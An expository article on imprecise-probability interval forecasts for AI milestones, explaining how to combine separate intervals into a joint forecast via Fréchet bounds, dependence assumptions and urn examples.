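# Combining separate interval forecasts of AI milestones into a joint forecast

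## What is an interval forecast, and what does it mean to combine two?

An AI milestone is a stated achievement that an outsider can check, such as a given score on a named test or a system doing a certain job without human help. Forecasters usually fix a deadline and give the probability that the milestone will be reached by then. Some give a single number. Others give a lower and an upper number because they think their evidence doesn't support anything more precise. Such a pair is called an interval forecast. The theory behind these pairs is called imprecise probability, and statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use it, mostly on questions unrelated to AI.

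In this invented example, a forecaster considers two milestones, A and B, with the same deadline. She gives A a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, written [0.5, 0.8], and B a probability in [0.3, 0.7]. She wants to use these forecasts to estimate how likely it is that both milestones arrive in time, an event that probability theorists call a conjunction. The lower and upper probabilities of the conjunction make up the joint interval.

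The common deadline matters because a floor for a later date may not hold for an earlier one. Suppose her interval for B referred to a date two years later than her interval for A, and she wanted the chance of both by the earlier date. Her ceiling of 0.7 for B would still hold, since B can't be more likely by the earlier date than by the later one. But she could no longer rely on her floor of 0.3, because she might think that B, if it comes at all, will come in the last month before the later date.

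Whether a forecaster can multiply the two intervals depends on how A and B are related, and neither interval contains that information.

### What the bounds mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the chance that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might say 0.75, but the evidence gives no reason to choose that number over 0.7497 or 0.75001.

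A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, will give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. Someone with an untested coin of unknown bias may also say 0.5, because nothing favors either side. The philosopher James Joyce argues that this difference is worth recording, and intervals make that easy, with exactly 0.5 for the tested coin and [0, 1] for the untested one. But width is only a rough measure of the amount of evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias provide more evidence than no witness, yet the interval may still be wide.

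To give the bounds an exact meaning, theorists turn to bets. Picture a ticket that pays 1 if A arrives by the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. The lower probability of A is the highest price at which the forecaster would buy the ticket; De Cooman, in *Imprecise probabilities*, likewise defines it as her highest rate for betting on the event. The upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one. With [0.5, 0.8] she buys at anything up to 0.5 and sells at anything from 0.8, and at 0.65 she does neither. (This assumes that each extra unit of money is worth the same to her and that she neither likes nor dislikes risk.)

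Selling a ticket on A at 0.8 is equivalent to paying 0.2 for a ticket on A not arriving, because either way she gains 0.8 if A doesn't arrive and loses 0.2 if it does. Her interval for A therefore determines her interval for A not arriving, which is [0.2, 0.5]. Her interval for B not arriving is [0.3, 0.7], the same as her interval for B.

Bruno de Finetti, who used such bets to justify the rules of probability, allowed no gap between the two prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he in effect assumed that a person who won't buy at some price must be willing to sell at it, which makes the two bounds equal. C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a theory of statistics without it.

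The philosopher Jon Williamson objects to dropping it because a person may turn down every bet except at wildly favorable odds, in which case her prices reflect her caution and very little of what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Mark Kaplan's worry that someone who names 0.8 because the questioner insists on a number may have no reason for choosing 0.8. Both points seem right. A reader who sees [0.3, 0.7] often can't tell whether the forecaster had little evidence or was just being cautious, and would do well to ask her.

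The bounds have another reading, which makes no mention of money. Replace the single probability distribution of ordinary theory with a set of them, the credal set, containing every distribution compatible with what the forecaster has said. Philosophers like to picture it as a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the committee as a whole stands for one person's belief. The lower probability of A is then the smallest figure that any member gives, and the upper probability is the largest. Writing $K$ for the credal set and $p$ for a member of it,

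$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{p\in K}p(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{p\in K}p(A).$$

The envelope theorem connects the two readings. It states that a person's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions. (Coherent means, roughly, that no combination of bets she accepts guarantees a loss.) So a forecaster who sets coherent prices behaves as if she had a committee.

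On the committee reading, every member also has an exact probability for A and B both happening, so the joint interval runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest. The difficulty is that her two intervals don't determine who is on the committee. For example, when a coin of unknown bias is tossed once, the interval for heads is [0, 1] and so is the interval for tails. Every member agrees that the two probabilities add up to one and that heads and tails can't both come up, but you can't infer either fact from the two intervals.

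### What two intervals leave open

Everything that the forecaster has said about A and B fits around the edge of a two-by-two table:

| | B arrives | B does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A arrives** | ? | ? | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| **A does not arrive** | ? | ? | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 |

Statisticians call the row and column totals the margins. The top left cell is the chance of both milestones, which she hasn't forecast directly. Her intervals limit the margins, but probability can still shift between the cells within those limits.

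*Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (Couso, Moral and Walley, 1999) has an example with exactly these margins. Someone draws one ball at random from each of two urns, which hold ten balls each. The first urn has five red balls, two white and three of unknown color, so the probability of drawing red is between 0.5 and 0.8. The second has three red, three white and four unknown, so the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. The example leaves open how the two draws are related. For instance, the balls in each urn might be numbered from 1 to 10, and one random number might pick the ball from both urns.

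Follow that through with particular colors. Say that the three unknown balls in the first urn are all white, and that two of the four unknown balls in the second are red, so that each urn has five red balls. If the red balls carry the numbers 1 to 5 in both urns, the two draws always match. If they carry 1 to 5 in the first urn and 6 to 10 in the second, the draws never match. And if someone picks the two balls with two separate random numbers, the colors have nothing to do with each other. Put "milestone arrives" for "red", and the cells of the table come out like this:

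| How the draws are related | Both arrive | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never match | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In every row, A and B each have probability 0.5, well within the forecaster's intervals. The probability of both still ranges from 0 to 0.5 across the rows, and she can't determine from her two intervals which row applies.

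Narrowing her intervals wouldn't remove the freedom in the overlap, because the overlap can vary even within a single row of the table, where the margins are already exact. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with two events drawn as circles inside a square of area one. The circles have areas of exactly 0.29 and 0.22. They can be separate, partly overlapping, or one inside the other, so the overlap can range from 0 to 0.22 while their areas stay the same.

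When a forecaster knows something about each of two events, A and B, but nothing about how they are related, she faces unknown dependence, which Couso and colleagues call unknown interaction. If she still picks one probability for the conjunction, she assumes a relation between A and B for which she has no evidence. That assumption may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from her intervals.

### Boole, Fréchet, Walley

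Work on the overlap is much older than most work on the meaning of the bounds. Ferson and colleagues trace it to George Boole, who considered interval bounds on certain probabilities in 1854. In 1935, Maurice Fréchet found limits on the probability of a conjunction, now called the Fréchet bounds, that hold whatever the dependence between the events.

Some writers also doubted that a single number can always express a belief. Boole thought it unphilosophical to claim that the strength of an expectation, taken as a feeling, has a numerical measure. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities can't be compared, so that neither is larger and they aren't equal either. Later authors disagreed about why a belief might need an interval. I.J. Good, on the usual reading, thought that a person has an exact probability but knows it only roughly. Isaac Levi thought that a person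 could know her own beliefs perfectly well and still decline to name a number, because the evidence doesn't warrant one.

Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought much of this together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, in its historical part, gives the book much of the credit for the field's name, and the book was for a long time the most complete account of the theory. The urns of Couso and colleagues come from a paper Walley co-wrote for the first international symposium on the subject, in Ghent in 1999.

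### Three things that people call an interval forecast

So far, "interval" has meant a pair of bounds on the probability of one event. The term has at least two other meanings, and it's easy to use the wrong kind of interval in a calculation.

An interval forecast can be a date range. For example, a forecaster might be 80% confident that milestone A will arrive between the start of 2028 and the end of 2035. Here the probability is a single number and the interval is a range of dates. Suppose she splits the remaining 20% evenly between earlier and later. Then her probability that A arrives before 2028 is 0.1, and her probability that it arrives by the end of 2035 is 0.9. Her probability that it arrives by the end of 2030 could be anywhere in [0.1, 0.9], unless she also says how the 80% is spread across the range. A score range, such as "between 60 and 75 points on this test next year", works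 the same way when the milestone is a score of 70.

Two date ranges also combine differently from two probability intervals. Both milestones have arrived once the later one has, so the joint forecast is for the later of two uncertain dates. Ferson and colleagues represent uncertain quantities like these with a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that bound the unknown cumulative distribution from below and above.

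An interval can also be a spread of answers from different people. For example, ten forecasters might each give a single probability for A, with the numbers running from 0.5 to 0.8. Perhaps none of the ten has an imprecise belief. Levi argued that a set of probabilities represents such a group better than an average does, since an average hides the disagreement. On that view, one can treat the ten as a literal committee. But then each member presumably has an opinion about A and B together, so it is natural to ask for it. The spreads for A and B alone don't show who gave which answer, so the person at 0.8 for A may be at 0.7 or 0.3 for B.

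None of these is a probability distribution over probabilities. A forecaster who says [0.5, 0.8] is not claiming that 0.65 is the most likely value, or that all values in the range are equally likely. If she did weight the values, she could average them into a single number, which would replace the interval.

### Separate questions and independent events

"Independent" is a treacherous word here, because it can describe how somebody collected the forecasts. A survey organizer might ask one expert about A and another about B, or ask the same expert on different days without showing her the earlier answer. That is independent elicitation. There are good reasons to do it, chiefly that it keeps one answer from coloring the other. Two *events* are independent when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other where it was. (With intervals this idea splits into several, but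 the rough version is enough for now.)

Two forecasts can be made independently even when the events they predict are dependent. Suppose two people in separate rooms each examine one of the numbered urns. They have never met, and neither knows that the other urn exists. The first gives [0.5, 0.8] for the probability of drawing red, and the second gives [0.3, 0.7]. If someone then draws a single random number and takes the ball with that number from both urns, the colors may match every time.

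Engineers have run into this problem. Ferson and colleagues describe safety analyses in which a fire or flood disables several components that were meant to work independently. A pump specialist and a valve specialist could each report an accurate failure rate, but neither report would show that the pump and valve are in the same basement, where one flood could disable both. For AI milestones, the shared factor might be the overall pace of progress in the field, which could bring A and B forward together or delay both.

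It would also be a mistake to infer that two milestones are dependent because one person's forecasts of them are. Someone who answers both questions in one sitting may well give muddled intervals because she still has her first answer in mind. But if the milestones are unrelated, they remain independent however badly she answers.

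## How do the bounds multiply, and how fast do they widen?

Suppose the forecaster had given exact probabilities, $a$ for milestone A and $b$ for milestone B. The row and column totals of the two-by-two table would then be fixed, so the probability $x$ that both milestones arrive would determine the other three cells. A arrives without B with probability $a-x$, B arrives without A with probability $b-x$, and neither arrives with probability $1-a-b+x$.

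| | B arrives | B does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A arrives** | $x$ | $a-x$ | $a$ |
| **A does not arrive** | $b-x$ | $1-a-b+x$ | $1-a$ |
| **Total** | $b$ | $1-b$ | $1$ |

A probability can't be negative, so each cell puts a limit on $x$. The top left cell requires $x\ge 0$, the two cells with a single arrival require $x\le a$ and $x\le b$, and the bottom right cell requires $x\ge a+b-1$. Together these give

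$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\; x\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. They are the tightest possible without further information, because any $x$ that meets the four conditions leaves four non-negative cells that add up to one, which is a valid probability distribution. So $x$ can equal either bound or any value in between. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) states that, given $a$ and $b$, a probability for the conjunction is coherent if and only if it lies within these bounds.

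The lower bound is less obvious than the upper bound. If A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.7, the two add up to 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the maximum of 1, so the probability of both must be at least 0.5. A forecaster who sets it lower can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose she will buy or sell tickets that each pay 1, at prices of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for both together. A trader sells her the first two for 1.5 and buys the third for 0.4, which leaves him with 1.1. If both milestones arrive, he owes her 2 and collects 1. If only one arrives, he owes 1, and if neither does, he owes nothing. He therefore keeps at least 0.1 in every case.

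In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to test AI forecasters. They asked language models logically related questions in separate queries and measured how much a trader could be sure of winning from the answers. One of their ten checks compares the probability of a conjunction with the Fréchet bounds. Overall, models whose answers allowed smaller guaranteed profits also forecast more accurately, though some of the checks were poor indicators of accuracy. The conjunction check can't detect the common mistake of multiplying the probabilities of linked events, because the product $ab$ always lies within the bounds, however closely the events are linked.

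All of this assumes that every combination of outcomes in the table is possible. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, call such events logically independent, and they need this condition to show that the bounds are the tightest available. AI milestones often violate it. If A is a score of at least 80 on some test and B is a score of at least 70 on the same test, A can't happen without B, so the probability of both is the probability of A. It helps to look for such links before doing any arithmetic.

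### The same bounds for intervals

When $a$ or $b$ goes up, neither Fréchet bound goes down. The lowest possible value for the conjunction therefore comes from the two lower probabilities, and the highest from the two upper ones. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use this property to calculate with interval endpoints alone, without searching the values inside. For intervals $[L_1,U_1]$ and $[L_2,U_2]$ the result is

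$$\big[\max(0,\;L_1+L_2-1),\;\min(U_1,U_2)\big].$$

*Probabilistic Agent Programs*, a paper on software that acts on uncertain data, credits this interval rule to Boole.

For the forecaster's intervals of [0.5, 0.8] for A and [0.3, 0.7] for B, the probability that both arrive has a lower end of $\max(0, -0.2)=0$ and an upper end of 0.7. Both ends are possible. One member of her committee gives A 0.5 and B 0.3 and thinks the two will never both arrive, so the joint probability is 0. Another gives A 0.8 and B 0.7 and thinks B will never arrive without A, so the joint probability is 0.7.

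A floor of zero means that her separate forecasts for A and B don't oblige her to pay anything for a ticket on both, not that she considers the conjunction impossible. The formula also shows which further research would narrow the joint bounds. Raising her floor for B from 0.3 to 0.5 would leave the joint floor at zero, since the two floors would add up to only 1. Raising it to 0.6 would lift the joint floor to 0.1. The joint ceiling is her ceiling for B, so lowering her ceiling for A from 0.8 to 0.7 wouldn't change it.

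### Independent, perfect and opposite dependence

If A and B are independent, the probability of both is $ab$. With intervals, take this for now to mean that every committee member multiplies. The product also never falls when $a$ or $b$ rises, so the joint interval is

$$[L_1L_2,\;U_1U_2]=[0.5\times 0.3,\;0.8\times 0.7]=[0.15,\;0.56].$$

The ends of this interval combine the low figure for A with the low figure for B, and the high with the high. She can't tell from her two intervals whether any committee member holds such a pair. Suppose that the members who are low on A are always high on B, with their pairs running in a straight line from (0.5, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.3). Their products then range only from 0.24 to about 0.35. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues distinguish dependence between the events themselves (the lower level) from dependence in the uncertainty about their probabilities (the upper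 level). Someone who uses the product rule for intervals assumes independence at the lower level and allows any pairing at the upper one.

Perfect dependence means that the two events overlap as much as their probabilities allow, so that the less likely one never happens without the other. The probability of both is then the smaller of $a$ and $b$, and for intervals the rule is

$$[\min(L_1,L_2),\;\min(U_1,U_2)]=[0.30,\;0.70].$$

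Ferson and colleagues suggest that engineers might assume something close to this for parts that come from one supplier and share a repair history. The rule also appears in the database literature, where *On A Theory of Probabilistic Deductive Databases* calls maximal overlap "positive correlation", a term that elsewhere includes much weaker relationships.

Opposite dependence means that the events overlap as little as possible. The probability of both is then $\max(0,a+b-1)$, which gives [0, 0.50] for the forecaster's intervals. The upper bound is above zero because a committee member who gives A 0.8 and B 0.7 must give at least 0.50 to both happening. Under opposite dependence, the events are mutually exclusive only when their probabilities add up to 1 or less.

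| How A and B are related | Both arrive | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown dependence | [0, 0.70] | 0.70 |
| Independence | [0.15, 0.56] | 0.41 |
| Perfect dependence | [0.30, 0.70] | 0.40 |
| Opposite dependence | [0, 0.50] | 0.50 |

The interval for unknown dependence takes its floor from opposite dependence and its ceiling from perfect dependence. Multiplication gives an answer between the two, so it is easy to mistake for a neutral choice. *Uncertainty Management for Fuzzy Decision Support Systems* (2013) reports that most expert systems (programs that reason from stored rules) instead evaluated "and" with an operator that assumes the strongest possible positive correlation. For the forecaster, this would give a floor of 0.30, double the 0.15 from multiplying.

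She may also want the chance that at least one milestone arrives. Under independence this is $a+b-ab$, but applying interval arithmetic to that formula can give the wrong interval. The sum $a+b$ is [0.8, 1.5] and the product $ab$ is [0.15, 0.56]. Subtracting the product's upper end from the sum's lower end, and its lower end from the sum's upper end, gives [0.24, 1.35], which extends above 1. The error arises because $a$ and $b$ each appear twice, and the calculation lets each be high in one place and low in the other. Ferson and colleagues recommend rewriting the formula as $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, so that each quantity appears only once. This gives the correct interval, [0.65, 0.94]. Under unknown dependence the interval is [0.5, 1].

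The same risk arises at every step when a computer program processes a long logical expression. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) describes such a program for Datalog, a language for querying databases, and proves that the true probability lies inside the interval the program computes, which is weaker than proving that the interval is the tightest possible. However, a plain conjunction of different milestones mentions each one only once, and combining them two at a time in any order gives the right bounds.

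### More than two milestones

For $n$ independent milestones, the forecaster multiplies the lower probabilities to get the joint lower bound and the upper probabilities to get the joint upper bound. The table shows the resulting interval when each milestone has the interval [0.6, 0.8], next to the interval for unknown dependence.

| Milestones | Independence | Width | Upper ÷ lower | Unknown dependence |
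|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.6, 0.8] | 0.20 | 1.3 | [0.6, 0.8] |
| 2 | [0.36, 0.64] | 0.28 | 1.8 | [0.2, 0.8] |
| 3 | [0.216, 0.512] | 0.296 | 2.4 | [0, 0.8] |
| 4 | [0.130, 0.410] | 0.28 | 3.2 | [0, 0.8] |
| 5 | [0.078, 0.328] | 0.25 | 4.2 | [0, 0.8] |
| 10 | [0.006, 0.107] | 0.10 | 17.8 | [0, 0.8] |

Whether the independent interval widens depends on how one measures its width. The ratio of the upper to the lower probability is $(U/L)^n$, so each added milestone multiplies it by the same factor, here 4/3. When the milestones have different bounds, their ratios multiply. In the forecaster's case, the ratio is 1.6 for A and about 2.3 for B, so the joint ratio is about 3.7.

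The absolute width behaves differently. It rises until the third milestone and then falls. Going from $n$ milestones to $n+1$ lowers the upper end by $U^n(1-U)$ and the lower end by $L^n(1-L)$. The interval gets wider as long as the lower end drops further, which happens when

$$\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^n<\frac{1-L}{1-U}.$$

Here the right-hand side is $0.4/0.2=2$. The left-hand side is about 1.78 for two milestones and 2.37 for three, so adding a third milestone widens the interval and adding a fourth narrows it.

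With higher probabilities, the joint interval's width peaks much later. If every milestone has the interval [0.9, 0.95], the joint interval keeps widening up to the thirteenth milestone, where it is about [0.25, 0.51]. A forecaster could therefore have an interval only 0.05 wide for each milestone and still not know whether the chance of reaching all thirteen is one in four or one in two.

The interval later narrows because both bounds approach zero, not because she knows more. For a bet, the width may still matter most. On a ticket that pays 1 if all ten milestones arrive, her buying and selling prices are only about 0.10 apart. But someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for the event might care far more about the ratio of the bounds, because the chance could be about 1 in 165 or about 1 in 9.

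Under perfect dependence none of this happens. Ten milestones at [0.6, 0.8] have a joint interval of [0.6, 0.8], just like one.

Under unknown dependence, the ceiling for $n$ milestones is the smallest of their upper probabilities. The floor is easiest to find by counting failures. Call $1-L_i$ the shortfall of milestone $i$, which is the largest chance the forecaster allows that it fails to arrive. The conjunction fails only if at least one milestone does, and the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. So the joint interval is

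$$\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-L_i)\Big),\;\min(U_1,\dots,U_n)\Big].$$

*Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the lower bound on the joint probability by adding one event at a time. Each new event reduces the bound by at most its shortfall, which is 1 minus its lower probability. The bound reaches zero once the shortfalls add up to 1. If every milestone has a lower probability of 0.6, each shortfall is 0.4, so the bound is 0.2 for two milestones and zero for three. For ten milestones, the bound is above zero only if their lower probabilities average more than 0.9.

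The joint probability of three milestones can actually be zero. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, and milestone A fails in futures 1 to 4, B in 5 to 8, and C in 9, 10, 1 and 2. Each milestone arrives in six of the ten futures, but no future contains all three. Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that the general bounds are the tightest possible for any number of logically independent events.

They also found that three events can all be perfectly dependent on one another, whatever their probabilities, but that opposite dependence between every pair may be impossible. It is impossible for the three milestones here. For every pair to overlap as little as possible, no two milestones could fail in the same future, but their probabilities of failure add up to 120%.

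### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

A forecaster who gives three careful intervals and gets back [0, 0.8] may doubt that the exercise was worth the effort. Ferson and colleagues quote Robert Williamson, who conceded in 1989 that such bounds can quickly become loose even in simple problems. He thought this showed the danger of assuming independence just to get a single value, not a flaw in interval probabilities.

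The running example supports him. The forecaster's intervals for A and B are the same in every row of the table of dependence assumptions, yet the joint interval is 0.70 wide when the dependence between A and B is unknown and 0.41 wide when they are assumed independent. The independence assumption accounts for the entire 0.29 difference, raising the lower bound by 0.15 and lowering the upper bound by 0.14.

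If ten milestones each have a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, assuming independence barely raises the lower bound on the probability that all ten happen, from 0 to 0.006, but it cuts the upper bound from 0.8 to 0.107. So someone who argues that all ten are unlikely to happen because each has at most an 80% chance is relying entirely on independence.

With exact probabilities, the gap between the Fréchet bounds equals the smallest of $a$, $b$, $1-a$ and $1-b$. At the midpoints of the forecaster's intervals, 0.65 and 0.5, the gap is 0.35. It is largest when both probabilities are 0.5 and shrinks when either is close to 0 or 1, so the complaint about width is fair for milestones in the middle of the range and much weaker elsewhere. For example, two milestones with intervals of [0.95, 0.99] have a joint interval of [0.90, 0.99] under unknown dependence, while multiplying would give about [0.90,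 0.98].

For rare events, the gap is small in absolute terms, but the ratio can be very large. Ferson and colleagues analyze a pressure tank that ruptures if the tank itself is faulty, if a certain relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. If the failure rates are known exactly and all the failures are independent, the chance of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system operates. The joint failure contributes less than 2 in 100 million to this, because the switch fails only once in 10,000 operations and that rate is multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other three parts fails.

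They then assumed a mild, specified correlation between the switch and the other three parts but assumed nothing about the relay, and the result hardly changed. When they also dropped the assumption about the switch and the other three parts, the upper bound rose to 13.5 in 100,000, nearly four times the traditional figure. The joint failure could now be as likely as a failure of the switch alone, which multiplying the probabilities would not have shown. They conclude that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default.

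Iskandar (2026) reaches a similar view with much larger tables. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* studies how many animals in an imported herd an inspector should test for disease. In one scenario, an optimization program searches all the ways of filling a 400-by-400 table whose totals are known, which is the forecaster's two-by-two problem on a larger scale. Analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges of plausible outcomes. This was partly guaranteed, because adding an assumption to the same inputs can never widen the bounds. The more useful finding is that dependence materially affected the estimated losses and the risk of very large ones.

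Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, answer the related charge that bounding methods are hopelessly pessimistic. They compare unsupported default inputs to "wishful thinking" and say that their own bounds are conservative without being "hyperconservative", because the bounds rule out the same impossible outcomes as an ordinary simulation would. But they are bounding a quantity, such as a sum of uncertain amounts, and ruling out impossible values may tell an analyst a good deal about it. Their defense helps less for a conjunction of several milestones with middling probabilities, where the interval [0, 0.8] rules out only the top fifth of the scale.

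The objection has some force, because an interval can be correct and still give little help to someone who has to choose. But the forecaster often knows more about A and B than she can express in two intervals. Even if she is confident only that neither milestone makes the other less likely, the lower bound on their joint probability rises from 0 to 0.15.

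## What does independence mean when probabilities are intervals?

With exact probabilities, independence has two common definitions. Milestones A and B are independent if the probability that both arrive is the product $ab$. They are also independent if learning whether A arrived leaves the probability of B where it was. A forecaster can use either definition, because each implies the other. If the probability of both is $ab$, dividing by $a$ gives the probability of B given A, and the result is $b$. (Events with probability zero need separate treatment.)

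With intervals, one definition can hold while the other fails. Couso and colleagues give a distribution that shows how, written here in fifty-ninths:

| | B arrives | B does not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A arrives** | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| **A does not arrive** | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| **Total** | 35 | 24 | 59 |

Suppose one member of the forecaster's committee holds this view. For that member, A and B are related, since B has probability 0.70 if A arrives and only about 0.37 if it doesn't. The probability of both is about 0.47, while multiplying the separate probabilities of A and B would give 0.40. But 0.70 and 0.37 both lie inside the forecaster's interval for B, [0.3, 0.7]. Similarly, A has probability 0.80 if B arrives and 0.50 if it doesn't, and both lie inside the interval for A, [0.5, 0.8]. So this member can belong to a committee whose interval for each milestone stays the same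 whether or not the other arrives. That condition on the intervals is called epistemic independence. *Independent Natural Extension* (de Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon) describes it as a property of the whole set of distributions that can't be explained by the properties of the individual members.

Requiring every member to multiply creates a problem, which Cozman shows in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* with an example of Richard Jeffrey's. One member gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, and another gives each 2/3. Both multiply, so they give the conjunction probabilities of 1/9 and 4/9. A third member, with probabilities halfway between theirs, gives each event 1/2 but gives the conjunction 5/18, more than the 1/4 that multiplying would give. Adding this member changes none of the forecaster's prices, because an average is never lower than the lowest figure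 or higher than the highest, so we can't tell from her bets whether every member multiplies.

### Six urn problems

Couso and colleagues describe six definitions of independence and conclude that different situations call for different ones. They compare the definitions by the probability that two balls drawn from separate urns have the same color, and most of their examples use the two urns with the forecaster's intervals. Here the urns are called A and B, and a red ball stands for a milestone that arrives, so two balls of the same color mean that both milestones arrive or neither does.

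Under unknown dependence, the balls might always match or never match, so the interval for "both or neither" is [0, 1].

Under random set independence, the balls of unknown color are still unpainted when they are drawn. Someone independently draws one ball from each urn, then paints any blank ball red or white by a procedure nobody knows. If both balls are blank, which happens with probability $0.3\times 0.4=0.12$, the painter may match them or not. The balls are certain to match only if both are drawn red or both white, which has probability $0.15+0.06=0.21$. They are certain to differ with the same probability, so the probability of a match lies in [0.21, 0.79]. This definition suits cases where independent processes settle some outcomes and an unknown process settles the rest. Something similar could happen if the same judge rules on every unclear milestone and might be lenient each time.

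Epistemic irrelevance applies in one direction only. Here the second ball is drawn from urn B1 if the ball from urn A is red, and from urn B2 if it is white. B1 and B2 each have three red balls, three white and four of unknown color, but they needn't have the same number of red balls. Seeing the ball from urn A doesn't change the interval for the second draw, which is [0.3, 0.7]. The chance of a match is highest if urn A has eight red balls, B1 has seven and B2 has three, which gives $0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.7=0.70$. The full interval for a match is [0.30, 0.70].

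The second ball does give information about the first. With the same numbers of red balls, a red second ball probably came from B1, so the ball from urn A was probably red. The probability of red from A rises from 0.8 to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, which is above her ceiling.

Epistemic independence requires irrelevance in both directions, so it excludes that combination. The highest chance of a match then comes from the table in fifty-ninths. If "both arrive" has a weight of 28, "only B" needs at least 7, because A can have a probability of at most 0.8 when B arrives. "Only A" needs at least 12, because B can have a probability of at most 0.7 when A arrives. With "only A" at 12, "neither" can be at most 12, because A must have a probability of at least 0.5 when B doesn't arrive. These weights give "both or neither" a share of 40/59, or 0.68. Raising "only A" and "neither" together would only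 pull that share toward one half. The full interval for the chance of a match is [0.32, 0.68]. The largest credal set that fits her two intervals and a judgement of epistemic independence is called the independent natural extension.

In the urn model of strong independence, each urn has a fixed but unknown number of red balls, and someone draws a ball from each by separate random procedures. Couso and colleagues justify this definition when each outcome comes from a random process with a single true probability, that probability lies in the stated interval, and the two processes are independent. The forecaster must also know of no link between the two true probabilities that would rule out some of the pairs. The probability of a match is then $1-a-b+2ab$ for some $a$ in [0.5, 0.8] and $b$ in [0.3, 0.7]. It ranges from 0.38, at $a=0.8$ and $b=0.3$, to 0.62, at $a=0.8$ and $b=0.7$.

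Repetition independence applies to repeated trials that share one unknown probability, as when the same system attempts the same kind of task twice with a fixed success rate. It can't apply to A and B, because their intervals differ. If two urns are both like urn A and have the same number of red balls, the chance of drawing white from the first and red from the second is $p(1-p)$, which ranges from 0.16 to 0.25. Strong independence would allow the urns to have different numbers of red balls, which gives [0.1, 0.4].

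| Judgement about A and B | Both or neither | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown dependence | [0, 1] | [0, 0.70] |
| Random set independence | [0.21, 0.79] | [0.15, 0.56] |
| A irrelevant to B | [0.30, 0.70] | [0.15, 0.56] |
| Epistemic independence | [0.32, 0.68] | [0.15, 0.56] |
| Strong independence | [0.38, 0.62] | [0.15, 0.56] |

### Why "both" has the same interval in four rows

The probability of both milestones is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The probability of A lies in [0.5, 0.8]. If A is irrelevant to B, the probability of B given A lies in [0.3, 0.7], so the probability of both lies between 0.15 and 0.56. A committee member's estimate of B's probability if A fails doesn't affect this calculation.

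The type of independence affects the probability of "both or neither". A joint distribution in the set can give B a probability of 0.7 if A arrives and 0.3 if it doesn't, which makes it likely that both arrive or neither does. Strong independence rules this out because the probability of B must be the same in both cases. Epistemic independence allows part of the difference.

Random set independence gives the same figures through a different calculation. The probability that both balls are certain to be red is $0.5\times 0.3$, and the probability that both could be red is $0.8\times 0.7$. Couso and colleagues state that the four definitions agree whenever the event pairs one outcome of the first draw with one of the second. "Neither ball is red" is such an event, with the interval [0.06, 0.35], so its complement, "at least one ball is red", has the interval [0.65, 0.94] under all four definitions.

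Someone betting that exactly one of the milestones will arrive, however, has to choose a definition of independence. "Exactly one" is the opposite of "both or neither", whose intervals are symmetric around one half, so the two events have the same bounds in each row of the table.

The choice of definition doesn't matter for events such as "at least two of three". Suppose a third milestone has the interval [0.4, 0.6]. Another arrival can never make "at least two" false, so the lowest probability comes from giving every milestone its lower figure, regardless of what has already happened, and the highest from giving each its upper figure. Letting one milestone's probability depend on another's outcome therefore doesn't widen the interval, which is [0.35, 0.79] under all four definitions. The same reasoning covers "at least $k$ of $n$" for any $k$, but it doesn't cover "exactly two of three",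 because a third arrival would make that false.

A forecaster who only wants the chance that both milestones arrive can therefore multiply the bounds if she would still give B [0.3, 0.7] after learning that A had arrived. She doesn't need to decide whether either milestone has a true probability.

### One unknown fact behind both urns

Couso and colleagues also consider linked urns, where the seven balls of unknown color, three in urn A and four in urn B, are all the same color. The draws themselves are still independent, but only two pairs of probabilities are possible. The probability of drawing red is 0.8 from urn A and 0.7 from urn B if the seven balls are red, and 0.5 and 0.3 if they are white.

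| | Strong independence | Linked urns |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | [0.38, 0.62] | [0.50, 0.62] |
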